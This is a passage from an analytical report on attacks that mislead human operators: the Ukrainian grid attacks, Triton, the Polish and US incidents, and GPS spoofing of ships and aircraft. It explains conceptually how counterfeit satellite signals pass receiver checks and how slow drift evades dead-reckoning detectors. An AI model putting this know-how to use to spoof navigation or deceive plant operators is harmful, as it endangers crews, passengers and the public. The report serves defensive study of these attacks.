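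However, the attack started only if the controller was connected to enough frequency converters of two particular makes, and neither the institute nor the IAEA knew which makes Natanz used. A bad batch of centrifuges could also explain why one module suffered so much more than its neighbour, though not why the machines took so long to fail. Langner adds that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

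The dates in the accounts don't agree either. WGBH reports that President Obama decided to continue the attacks and that a new version of the code brought down 1,000 centrifuges a week later. The New York Times places his decision after Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010, at least half a year after the loss shown in the IAEA's figures. Either there were two such losses or one of the dates is wrong.

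The centrifuge failures, whatever their cause, did not stop enrichment. Output rose between November 2009 and February 2010, although the plant still performed well below its design and later needed more gas for the same amount of product. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the institute found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. Sanger, by contrast, gives an official US estimate that the attacks set Iran back 18 months to two years, but says that some outside experts don't believe it.

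There is even less evidence about the overpressure attack. The institute calculated that the attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade (18%) if the feed stage survived, and up to a third if it did not. In the plant's first phase of operation, up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed, much more than Iran had expected. That is close to the lower estimate, but the institute points out that incompetent operation could have caused the same crash rate.

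## Misled operators in the Ukrainian grid attacks and the Triton intrusion

Stuxnet replayed old readings that no longer matched the state of the plant. Most later attacks on grids and plants were cruder. Attackers took over the operators' controls or blanked their screens, and the operators knew at once that something was wrong. In a few cases, though, the attackers also tried to mislead the operators, mainly about whether the protective equipment would still act.

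### Losing the view and getting a false one

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, part of which covers industrial systems. Its entry *Loss of View* (2020) describes a lasting loss of information that ends only when someone restarts the equipment on site or runs it by hand, though the process itself may continue undisturbed. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of View* covers a temporary loss, after which the display recovers once the interference stops. Loss of control means that operators cannot issue commands, even after the attacker has gone.

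In MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020), operators still receive information, but the attacker has changed it, so the process may be in a very different state from the one shown on the screen. Only this last type is false feedback as this report uses the term.

In the water tank example, if the display goes blank during normal running, the operator knows that the level was between 0.8 and 1.2 m a moment ago. The tank could run dry in 16 minutes if the pump stays off, or overflow in 36 if it stays on, so the operator has 16 minutes to get someone to the tank with a dipstick. If the display shows a false 1.0 m instead, the operator has no reason to send anyone.

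| Event | What operators lost | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control, then view | Nothing reported |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Control and view | Relays that seemed available, possibly a misleading relay status |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Neither, until the plant shut down | Safety controllers that seemed sound |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | View and remote control | Nothing reported |
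| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Control of the turbine and water treatment | Maintenance work that offered an innocent explanation |
| US water utilities, 2026 | View | Nothing reported |
| Several US sectors, 2026 | Some shutdowns and alarms | False data on displays, and silence from the alarms |

MITRE's own examples are just as uneven. By the autumn of 2026, its entry on loss of view listed nine attackers, campaigns or malicious programs. The April 2025 version of its entry on manipulation of view listed two, Stuxnet and the malware from the 2016 attack in Ukraine. Manipulation is harder to carry out, which probably explains much of the gap. But companies may also miss some cases of it, because they always notice blank screens but may record an attack that used a well-made false picture as a breakdown.

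### Ukraine, December 2015: an accurate view and no control

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. The two main accounts draw on different evidence. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, relies on interviews with the companies' staff. ICS-CERT could not independently review the technical evidence. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, draws mostly on public sources. The SANS team also saw some technical data, but it had no recordings of network traffic from the attack and no logs from the field devices.

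The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. At about 3:30 p.m. they began opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how operators at the Chernivtsi company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers. At the Kyiv regional company, the attackers sent commands directly to the server that manages the network. About half an hour later, cursors began moving at the company that serves the Ivano-Frankivsk region. (E&E News has the lights going out in Ivano-Frankivsk first, at 3:30, so the order is uncertain.)

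The dispatchers' keyboards and mice no longer worked, but according to ICS-CERT they could still watch what the attackers were doing. Neither account mentions false readings. The dispatchers therefore had a roughly correct picture of the grid while the power went off, but could not act on it. The feedback path of the control loop still worked, but the attackers controlled the command path.

The dispatchers lost their view of the grid later, when the attackers tried to hinder the recovery. The attackers ran a program called KillDisk that made many of the companies' computers unusable. They also corrupted the firmware of the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. Neither the companies nor the manufacturer could repair these devices, so even a dispatcher with a working computer could not have closed a breaker remotely. SANS and E-ISAC attribute the outage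 to the loss of control and say that the loss of view only delayed restoration.

The attackers also interfered with power supplies and telephones. At one company they scheduled the main data centre's backup power to switch off several hours after the first breaker opened. At another they targeted the internal telephone server and cut the control room off from its regional offices and substations. Thousands of calls blocked the Kyiv company's call centre for three hours.

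SANS and E-ISAC first thought the attackers' calls were meant to stop customers from telling the operators how far the outage had spread. They later thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate the customers. A customer who reports an outage by phone gives the company feedback that does not pass through its control system. ICS-CERT reports that the attackers' calls hampered both these reports and coordination among the staff.

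Crews then drove to the substations and operated the equipment by hand. The Kyiv company had restored 30 substations after three hours, and Idaho National Laboratory puts the whole outage at six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running their substations manually because they could not operate the breakers remotely.

The number of substations affected is less certain than the number of customers. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 across the three companies but thought the true figure was higher, which it must be if one company alone lost 30. ICS-CERT puts the total at more than 50.

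None of the companies had a plan for an attack of this kind. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the companies' experience of running the network by hand, and warns that American utilities depend more on automation. It advises operators to plan how to run or shut down a process safely, assuming that the control system is actively working against them. Such a plan goes further than one for a failed computer, where staff may still trust the parts that seem to work.

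In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors, in an update to ICS-CERT's public alert.

### Ukraine, December 2016: restoring power without protection

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv shut down, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. At first this looked like a weaker repeat of the 2015 attack. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) compared the two attacks a few weeks later and noted that the second hit a single substation. The attackers had also only deactivated the remote control equipment, whereas in 2015 they had ruined it.

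Researchers who later analysed the malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, found that it could send commands to breakers without a person controlling it. It also contained a module for disabling protective relays. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second when it detects a fault. Without the relay, the fault current continues to flow and can burn out a transformer or a line.

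Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, put these parts together in a 2019 paper that reinterpreted the event as an attack on protection. In his reading, the attack had three stages:

1. The malware opened the breakers and caused the outage.
2. It wiped data on the control computers, so the operators could no longer see the state of the substation or operate it remotely.
3. It disabled the relays while the lines were still dead.

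The operators would then have gone to the substation and closed the breakers by hand as quickly as possible, as they had successfully done a year earlier. They would have put lines back into service without knowing that the relays had stopped protecting them. They would have given the dangerous command themselves, in good faith. The attackers would not have needed a false reading, because the operators would have assumed the relays were working and had lost the screens that might have shown otherwise.

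The first two stages worked well enough to cause an outage and force a manual recovery. The third failed because a programming error sent the messages meant for the relays to the wrong network addresses. Crews restored power in about an hour, and nobody reported damage to the grid.

The evidence that the attackers meant to disable the relays is strong, since the module had no other use. We can only infer what they expected to happen next. A line re-energised without its relay is damaged only if a fault or an overload occurs and no other protection clears it, and transmission grids normally have backup protection. A crew on site might also have noticed that the relay was disabled. The attackers may just have wanted a longer outage. But Slowik's explanation accounts better for the order of the steps, because disabling relays on lines without power has no effect until someone re-energises them.

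MITRE also lists the malware under manipulation of view. One module could send a status value that the equipment reads as "out of limits", which would mislead operators about the relays. This fits Slowik's interpretation, but no public account shows that anyone in Kyiv saw the false status or acted on it.

### Triton: a safety system that would have looked sound

The relay module failed, but a 2017 intrusion at a Saudi Arabian petrochemical plant used the same idea of removing protection that people still rely on. The attackers targeted the plant's safety instrumented system, a separate controller with its own sensors and valves whose only task is to shut the plant down when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. The safety system is supposed to act even if the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, goes wrong or someone takes it over.

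For the water tank, the safety system could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water reaches 2.5 m. The level normally never exceeds 1.2 m, so the switch does nothing for years. If someone removes it, the pump in a sensible design stops and the operator investigates. But if someone moves it up to 3.5 m, above the rim, the pump runs as before and every reading stays the same. Only a test would reveal the change, for example if a technician lifted the float by hand at 2.5 m and the pump kept running.

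CISA's *Inhibit Response Function* says that protective functions are usually dormant, so their reports can look normal even after someone has altered them not to respond to danger. MITRE ATT&CK classifies this as loss of safety, separate from its categories for view and control. An unnoticed change is worse than an obvious failure because people act on the protection they think they have. A plant manager who knew the safety system was out of service would reduce the load or stop production.

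American reporters later identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast. Its safety controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model, which has three processors that run the same program and check one another. The intruders reached the engineering computer used to program these controllers and installed malware, later known as Triton or Trisis, on the controllers.

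On 4 August 2017, some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut down part of the plant. In December, the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated, reported that the program code in the redundant processors had failed a comparison. The controllers were designed to respond this way to any internal disagreement, accidental or not, and the shutdown led to the discovery of the intrusion. Such a comparison detects tampering only if the attacker fails to make the copies agree.

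The August shutdown was the second. In June, a single safety controller had tripped, and the vendor examined it and reportedly found a mechanical fault. This account comes mainly from Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August response and described it publicly in 2019. If it is right, the plant then ran for about two months with the intruders still in its network and a safety system that the vendor had just checked.

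The intruders' final goal is not known. The malware let them read and change the controllers' memory and programs, but investigators did not find a finished program for causing a particular accident. FireEye considered three possibilities. The intruders could shut down the plant at any time, which would cost money but endanger nobody. They could alter the safety limits and wait for an ordinary malfunction to cause damage. Or they could alter the limits and then use the main control system, which they could also access, to push the plant into a dangerous state.

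FireEye concluded, with moderate confidence, that the shutdown was an accident during preparations for physical damage. That seems reasonable, because anyone who only wanted to stop production could have used the main control system and left the safety controllers alone. In an indictment made public in 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and alleged that the conspirators meant the plant to run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. No court has tested this allegation. The explosion or toxic gas release described in press accounts could happen at such a plant, but there is no public evidence that the intruders had chosen either.

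Triton therefore belongs only partly under manipulation of view. No one has reported a false temperature or pressure on an operator's screen. The false information would have been the routine indication that the safety system was ready, which would have remained believable until the plant needed that system.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes damage to the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations are usually unmanned, and the regional grid operators supervise them remotely. The attackers damaged the units that relay readings and commands, so the grid operators lost communication with the farms, although the farms kept producing electricity.

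This is nearly a pure loss of view and remote control. The grid operators did not receive false figures, and the process was undisturbed. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays, which the attackers in Kyiv had tried and failed to do nine years earlier. CERT Polska reports no attempt to make operators re-energise lines without working relays.

On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe the computers of a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

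Official accounts differed on how serious the attacks were. A senior minister said they came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The minister's figure is close to the number of people who depend on the large plant for heat, so the loss of heating may have been the greater danger.

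Investigators recognised a third part of the attack only later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes this part, which affected a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m. the plant's steam turbine and water treatment stopped. According to the staff, the attackers had switched the controllers to "stop" and set passwords that kept anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The loss of control was visible, and at about 7:30 the staff began resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. No customer lost heat or electricity.

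The staff understood the state of the plant but misjudged the cause. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so the staff spent more than two and a half hours restoring equipment that the attackers could still reach. A wrong belief about the cause can be dangerous even when every reading is true, because an attacker, unlike a contractor who made a mistake, might undo the repairs.

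The attackers also needed feedback. They opened the supervisory system's web page as their last recorded action inside the plant's network before destroying the device they had used to get in. CERT Polska thinks they were most likely checking what they had achieved.

The Record reports that the wider campaign was formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, though CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

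### False displays and silent alarms in the United States, 2026

In the summer of 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at several American water utilities. The utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers and the lift stations that pump sewage uphill, which MITRE classifies as a loss of view. As with the blank display on the tank, the remedy was at least clear, because someone could go to the tower and check.

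The campaign that has disrupted controllers since at least March 2026, which the FBI and CISA attribute to a group affiliated with Iran, comes closer to deception. The intruders manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning to operators. At one site, they loaded a program that overrode the instructions keeping the process within safe limits but retained those that downstream equipment needed, so the rest of the plant would have continued to receive the expected signals.

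An alarm that stays silent is feedback too, because operators take the silence to mean that no limit has been passed. If an intruder deletes the tank's high-level alarm and holds the display at 1.0 m, the screen and the silence seem to confirm each other, although the intruder produced both.

The advisory reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. It does not describe an accident or how long any operator believed a false display. The campaign is therefore better evidence that attackers can combine these changes than of how well the combination deceives operators. MITRE lists the campaign under loss of view because the changes "may disrupt operators view", but false data on a working screen better fits MITRE's definition of manipulation of view.

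The countermeasures the agencies recommend for one manufacturer's controllers include turning the physical mode switch to "run", which someone has to do at the controller. The Triconex controllers in Saudi Arabia had a similar key switch, and investigators found that it had been in the position that allowed programming.

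## Ships that followed false satellite positions

An attacker usually has to get into a plant's network before they can mislead its operators. A ship's satellite receiver takes its signals from the open air, so an attacker needs only a radio transmitter within range to mislead it. Satellite navigation systems, of which GPS is the best known, are collectively called GNSS. Jamming blocks their signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it keeps reporting a position, but a false one.

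### How a counterfeit signal takes over

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts this into a distance. Its clock is not very accurate, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by the same 300 m:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. With more than four, it can check whether the distances agree. If one satellite's signal is faulty, its distance doesn't fit the others and the receiver can discard it.

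A forger gets past this check by choosing a false position, calculating the distances that a receiver there would measure, and timing every counterfeit signal to match. The measured distances then fit one another, so the residuals (the differences between the measured distances and those the calculated position implies) stay as small as usual. Moving the reported position by 200 m changes each signal's timing by at most 0.7 microseconds.

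Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil GPS signals are easy to counterfeit because their format is public and they are neither encrypted nor authenticated.

The receiver follows each signal by matching it against a stored copy of the satellite's code, near the signal's predicted arrival time. A strong counterfeit at the wrong moment could break this match, and the crew would see the receiver lose its position. MIT Technology Review's *“Spoofers” Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013) describes a method that avoids this. The false signal arrives exactly aligned with the true one, and its strength slowly rises until it takes over. The forger then starts to shift its timing. The receiver never loses a signal and the position never jumps, so nothing sets off an alarm. A second GPS receiver on the same ship picks up the same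 counterfeit, so its reading agrees with the false position.

### How the ship leaves its track

Most large ships have an autopilot that holds a compass heading. A second controller, either a program or an officer, compares the ship's satellite position with the planned track and adjusts that heading. The ship's distance to the left or right of the track is the cross-track error, which the second controller tries to keep at zero.

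Suppose a ship is travelling at 15 knots (7.7 metres a second) exactly on its track, and a forger makes the reported position drift to the right at 0.5 metres a second. The controller turns the ship about 4° to the left to cancel the drift. The reported position returns to the track and stays there, while the ship actually moves left at 0.5 metres a second. After just under seven minutes, it is 200 metres off its track. The controller is working correctly throughout, but it can only bring the reported error to zero by creating a real error equal and opposite to the forger's offset.

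The compass shows the ship pointing 4° to the left of its course on the chart, but a current of about one knot pushing the ship to the right would produce the same difference. Officers routinely estimate currents from this difference, so they would treat the drift introduced by the forger as a current in their calculations.

A forger can also falsify a ship's position along its track. This causes no correction at first, but the ship makes its next turn in the wrong place.

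### The White Rose of Drachs

Bhatti and Humphreys, then at the University of Texas at Austin, tried this in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, at the invitation of those on board. Their device received the true signals through an antenna on the aft deck and sent counterfeit signals towards the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. The captain and his crew did the job of the track-keeping program by hand, steering along straight lines and correcting the course whenever the reported position strayed.

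The false drift was 0.5 metres a second until the yacht was 200 metres off its track, then 2 metres a second until it was 700 metres off. After that, the yacht continued on a parallel track. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded and that the monitors showed no sign of the change.

Accounts differ on whether people aboard noticed the turns. In UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), Humphreys recalls that "we could all feel it" when the yacht turned, though the chart showed a straight line. The wake was visibly curved. But according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, the course changes were too subtle for the crew to detect, even though they knew about the test. Both accounts may be right about different stages, since the slow drift required a turn of about 4° and the fast one about 15°.

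Afterwards, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the recorded data through their own detector. It uses dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The detector adds an estimate of the current and compares the result with the GPS position at fixed intervals. It divides the difference by the expected error, squares the result, and raises an alarm if the squared value passes a threshold. They chose the threshold to give one false alarm a month.

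If the interval between tests is too short, the ship has hardly moved off its predicted position by the next test, but if it is too long, the forger can finish the attack between two tests. For the yacht, with a safe corridor of 200 m on either side, the best interval was about 250 seconds. With the paper's settings, the position then has to shift by roughly 160 m between tests to set off the alarm. The slow stage of the attack shifted it by 125 m in that time, and the fast stage by up to 500 m.

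The detector missed the slow stage. Bhatti and Humphreys tried five test schedules, which differed only in when the first test took place, and in four of them the detector caught the fast stage before the yacht was 700 m off its track. The yacht's speed log, which measures speed through the water, was not working, so they assumed a constant 15 knots.

Their calculations for other corridors are not much more encouraging. They assume the drift speed that is worst for the defender:

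| Distance off track that counts as hazardous | Chance that the ship gets there before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 200 m (the yacht) | About 90% |
| 3 km | About 67%, with a test every 100 minutes |
| 7 km or more | Close to zero |

Dead reckoning can therefore protect a ship in the open ocean but not one approaching a harbour. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably do better against a slow attack. Radar can reveal a false position if a coastline appears in the wrong place, but its range is about 20 km at best, and the yacht was about 30 miles from land, according to MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*.

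The experiment is good evidence that a ship will follow a false position. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could mislead one, because the transmitter was on board with an unobstructed path to the antennas. An attacker on another vessel would have to track the target by radar, which Bhatti and Humphreys consider routine.

### The Royal Majesty: the same error without a forger

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt. A 1997 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, traces the ship's position error to a loose antenna cable.

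The cable came apart about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning and kept sending positions to the autopilot, without correcting for wind or current. Over the next 33 hours, wind and current pushed the ship 17 nautical miles (31 km) west of its planned track, an average of about 0.26 metres a second. This was roughly half the speed of the slow stage on the White Rose.

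The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 m. But the GPS receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed while the ship drifted away from both. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's program did not read that mark.

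The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS display, so the plot always matched the electronic map. Several other cues did not depend on GPS:

| Cue | What it could have told the officers | Why it changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS display | The position no longer came from satellites | They copied the coordinates without noticing the letters |
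| Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land | The ship's true position | They treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | The water was too shallow, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still on the harbour setting, 0 m, and could not sound |
| First buoy of the traffic lane | This was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away from the right one | It appeared on radar when and where the chief officer expected it, and glare kept him from seeing it |
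| Second buoy | It was missing | The second officer thought the radar might not have picked it up |
| High red lights to port | These were radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the lane | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' report but did nothing |
| Blue and white water ahead | There could be shoals ahead | He again acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them a mile apart. The true difference must have been well over ten miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

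According to the investigators, the officers trusted the map because GPS had been reliable for more than three years and the map looked convincing. Earlier GPS failures had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers relied on the alarm and stopped watching the display. They judged each new cue by whether it fitted the map. The second officer falsely told the master that he had seen the second buoy, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Unlike the faulty feedback caused by the loose cable, his report was false feedback, even though he probably believed that the ship was where it should be.

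After the accident, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on the bridge, and a second GPS unit became standard. Bhatti and Humphreys note that neither change helps against spoofing, because the signals never disappear and both units receive the counterfeit signals. In a spoofing attack, the letters on the display would not have appeared, but every other cue in the table would still have been available except Loran-C, which the US Coast Guard abandoned in 2010.

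### Interference in the Black Sea, the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea

When they wrote their paper, Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind. Spoofing is now common in several seas. In 2017, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, publicised spoofing across a wide area of the Black Sea, according to its *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

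The best survey so far, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), uses AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and GPS position. It covers broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The researchers looked for movements no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, or a jump of more than 5 km from the predicted position. They kept only areas where many ships showed such movements together, since a broken transmitter affects only one ship. This left 31 areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports support 13 of the 22, and the only evidence for the other nine is the pattern of ship movements.

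The Black Sea was the worst affected, with 902 to 2,297 vessels, depending on how strict the criteria were. Many appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Spoofing was already persistent in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war, which brought interference across the whole Persian Gulf. Off Gaza, ships' reported positions jumped to an airport in Jordan, probably because of air defences that were not aimed at ships.

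A crew that sees its ship plotted at an airport knows the position is wrong, so the effect is closer to a loss of view than to deception, although the signal is counterfeit. The straight false tracks that Raymaker and colleagues found in the Red Sea are more dangerous, because a ship could plausibly have sailed them. A slow attack like the one on the White Rose would not appear in the survey, since 700 m is far below its 5 km threshold. The survey's figures are therefore a minimum, and they are weak evidence of how often ships have followed a false position.

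Some crews falsify their own ship's position. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that were probably doing so. These crews know where their ship is, but they deceive the regulators and insurers who follow it by satellite. Switching off the ship's automatic identification system (AIS) would be simpler, but a ship that stops transmitting attracts suspicion.

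### The grounding of MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia, 304 m long, ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 after a stop at Port Sudan. Many accounts give spoofing as the cause, but this conclusion comes from companies that analyse ship-tracking data. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward named spoofing as the likely cause three days after the grounding. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports Pole Star Global's firmer finding that fake signals had given the crew a wrong position.

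Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reported that the owner had not publicly confirmed this. Raymaker and colleagues also attribute the grounding to spoofing, but they cite Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia*, a short notice that lists the cause as still under investigation and refers to news reports of jamming.

The evidence that the ship's reported position was false is much better. Its AIS track jumped onto a straight line before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships had shown false tracks in January 2025 at the same latitude to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre. The false tracks almost certainly came from the same source.

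It is less clear that the crew followed the false position. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the track, one to a point some 80 km inland, which an officer watching the chart could hardly have missed. The crew may have trusted a believable stretch of the false track between the jumps. Or they may have known that GPS was useless and made a mistake navigating without it, in which case the interference contributed to the grounding even though no one believed the false position. AIS data cannot settle this, because it shows the position the receiver calculated, not what the officers believed. For the Royal Majesty, the NTSB had the officers' testimony, the chart they had plotted and the ship's own records.

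## False positions, traffic and warnings in the cockpit

Aircraft use the same open satellite signals as ships, and counterfeit signals capture their receivers in the same way. But an airliner uses the receiver's output in many more places. The *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) lists at least 16 essential onboard systems that depend on GPS. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in international flight operations, produced the report with contributions from 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and officials.

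Most of the transmitters belong to military units, which use them to confuse drones and guided weapons. The workgroup found no direct attack on a civil aircraft, but an airliner's wrong position is still false feedback, because the transmitter's operator wants receivers to calculate the wrong position.

### From one receiver to the rest of the aircraft

The flight management computer holds the planned route and directs the autopilot. It can calculate the aircraft's position from GPS, from radio beacons on the ground, or from the inertial reference system, whose gyroscopes and accelerometers track movement from a known starting point. Older computers try GPS first, then the other sources in a fixed order. Newer ones choose the source with the highest stated accuracy, which may be a GPS receiver picking up false signals. The aircraft can then drift or turn off its route without the crew noticing.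 In September 2023, one aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

A large position error can stop the computer from using the ground beacons that could reveal it. The computer looks up each beacon's location in a database and ignores those that seem too far from the aircraft's supposed position. If that position is several hundred kilometres off, the computer rejects the beacons nearest the aircraft. The water tank's controller discarded its only accurate gauge for a similar reason.

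A traditional inertial system takes nothing from GPS in flight, so spoofing cannot affect it then. Many systems built since about 2010 are hybrids that use GPS to correct the slow drift of their own estimate, so a false GPS position can corrupt that estimate. A hybrid also calculates a purely inertial position, which drifts but is not affected by spoofing. Even a traditional system will give a wrong position if the crew sets its starting point from a false GPS position on the ground.

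The aircraft's clock takes the time and date from GPS, and during spoofing it may jump into the past or well into the future. Controllers and pilots exchange text messages over a data link that stamps each message with the time. On one of the two networks in use, the ground system can reject messages with the wrong time and disconnect the aircraft. On the other, messages still get through but may carry a warning that they are late.

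The terrain warning system has two parts. The basic part uses a radio altimeter, a downward-pointing radar that measures height above the ground, and GPS spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced part looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database, and it relies on GPS for the altitude. An aircraft cruising at 11,000 m whose receiver reports sea level may therefore get a loud "pull up" command even though it is well above any terrain. These false warnings can begin long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area, and some continue until landing. A false altitude that is too high could keep the system silent as the aircraft approaches a mountain.

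Finally, the aircraft passes the error on to controllers and other aircraft through ADS-B, the radio broadcast by which it reports its position. The broadcast position comes from GPS alone, even when the aircraft has a better one from another source.

### Why the instruments can agree

As on a ship, consistent counterfeit signals pass the receiver's own check for a faulty satellite. Comparing instruments can fail too, because several of them may depend on the same receiver. A pilot who sees the same position on the map, on the hybrid inertial display and in the ADS-B data has looked at one GPS measurement three times. The Royal Majesty's autopilot made the same mistake when it compared two positions that came from one compass and one speed log. What matters is where each reading comes from:

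| What the crew can look at | Where it comes from during spoofing | Value as a check on GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Map display | The flight management computer, which may be following GPS | None if it is |
| Second GPS receiver | Usually the same counterfeit signals | A disagreement is a warning, but agreement proves little |
| Hybrid inertial position | Inertial sensors corrected by GPS | Weak |
| Pure inertial position | Inertial sensors alone | Good, though it drifts |
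| Beacon that the crew tunes by hand | A radio station on the ground | Good, but some spoofed areas have few beacons |
| Wristwatch | The time the pilot set before departure | Good, for time only |
| Controller's radar | An antenna on the ground | Good within radar coverage |

The workgroup recommends carrying a handheld GPS receiver as well. It uses the same signals as the aircraft's own receiver, but the false ones come from the ground. So if the pilot uses the aircraft's frame to shield the handheld from the horizon and leaves it a view of the sky, it may still pick up the real satellites.

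A receiver can also appear to work normally after spoofing and fail hours later. It stores each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time. Suppose a transmitter imitates satellites that are below the horizon and sets the time a few hours ahead. The receiver stores false orbits for them. Once the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver locks on to the real satellites overhead, whose stored orbits are correct, and shows the right position. Later in the flight, these satellites set and the imitated ones rise. Their false orbits seem newer than the real data, so the receiver keeps them and calculates the wrong distances to these satellites. Eventually it has false orbits for most of the satellites it uses.

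The workgroup thinks this may have happened to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. After spoofing early in the flight, its recorded track kept jumping all the way to America. A failing receiver that repeatedly restarted its calculation would explain the jumps, whereas an inertial system would have drifted smoothly. The workgroup based this diagnosis on the shape of the track, without examining the receiver. Manufacturers program their receivers differently, so the sequence will not follow every encounter with spoofing.

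### How many flights

The present wave began in September 2023 with about 20 reports from aircraft over northern Iraq. OPSGROUP estimates that an average of 300 flights a day received false positions in January 2024, rising to about 1,500 a day by August. Between 15 July and 15 August 2024, 41,000 flights received false positions, most often near Cyprus. Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services made these estimates by searching ADS-B broadcasts for impossible positions. This method would miss subtle errors, so the true number may be much higher.

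Later publications have not always distinguished jamming from spoofing. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, cites the same workgroup for more than 3,000 spoofing and jamming incidents a day in August 2024. The workgroup's own figure is half that and covers only spoofed flights. The airlines' association IATA found that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to African Pilot's *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* (2025). Jamming usually causes a loss of signal, so this increase is poor evidence of how often aircraft received a false position.

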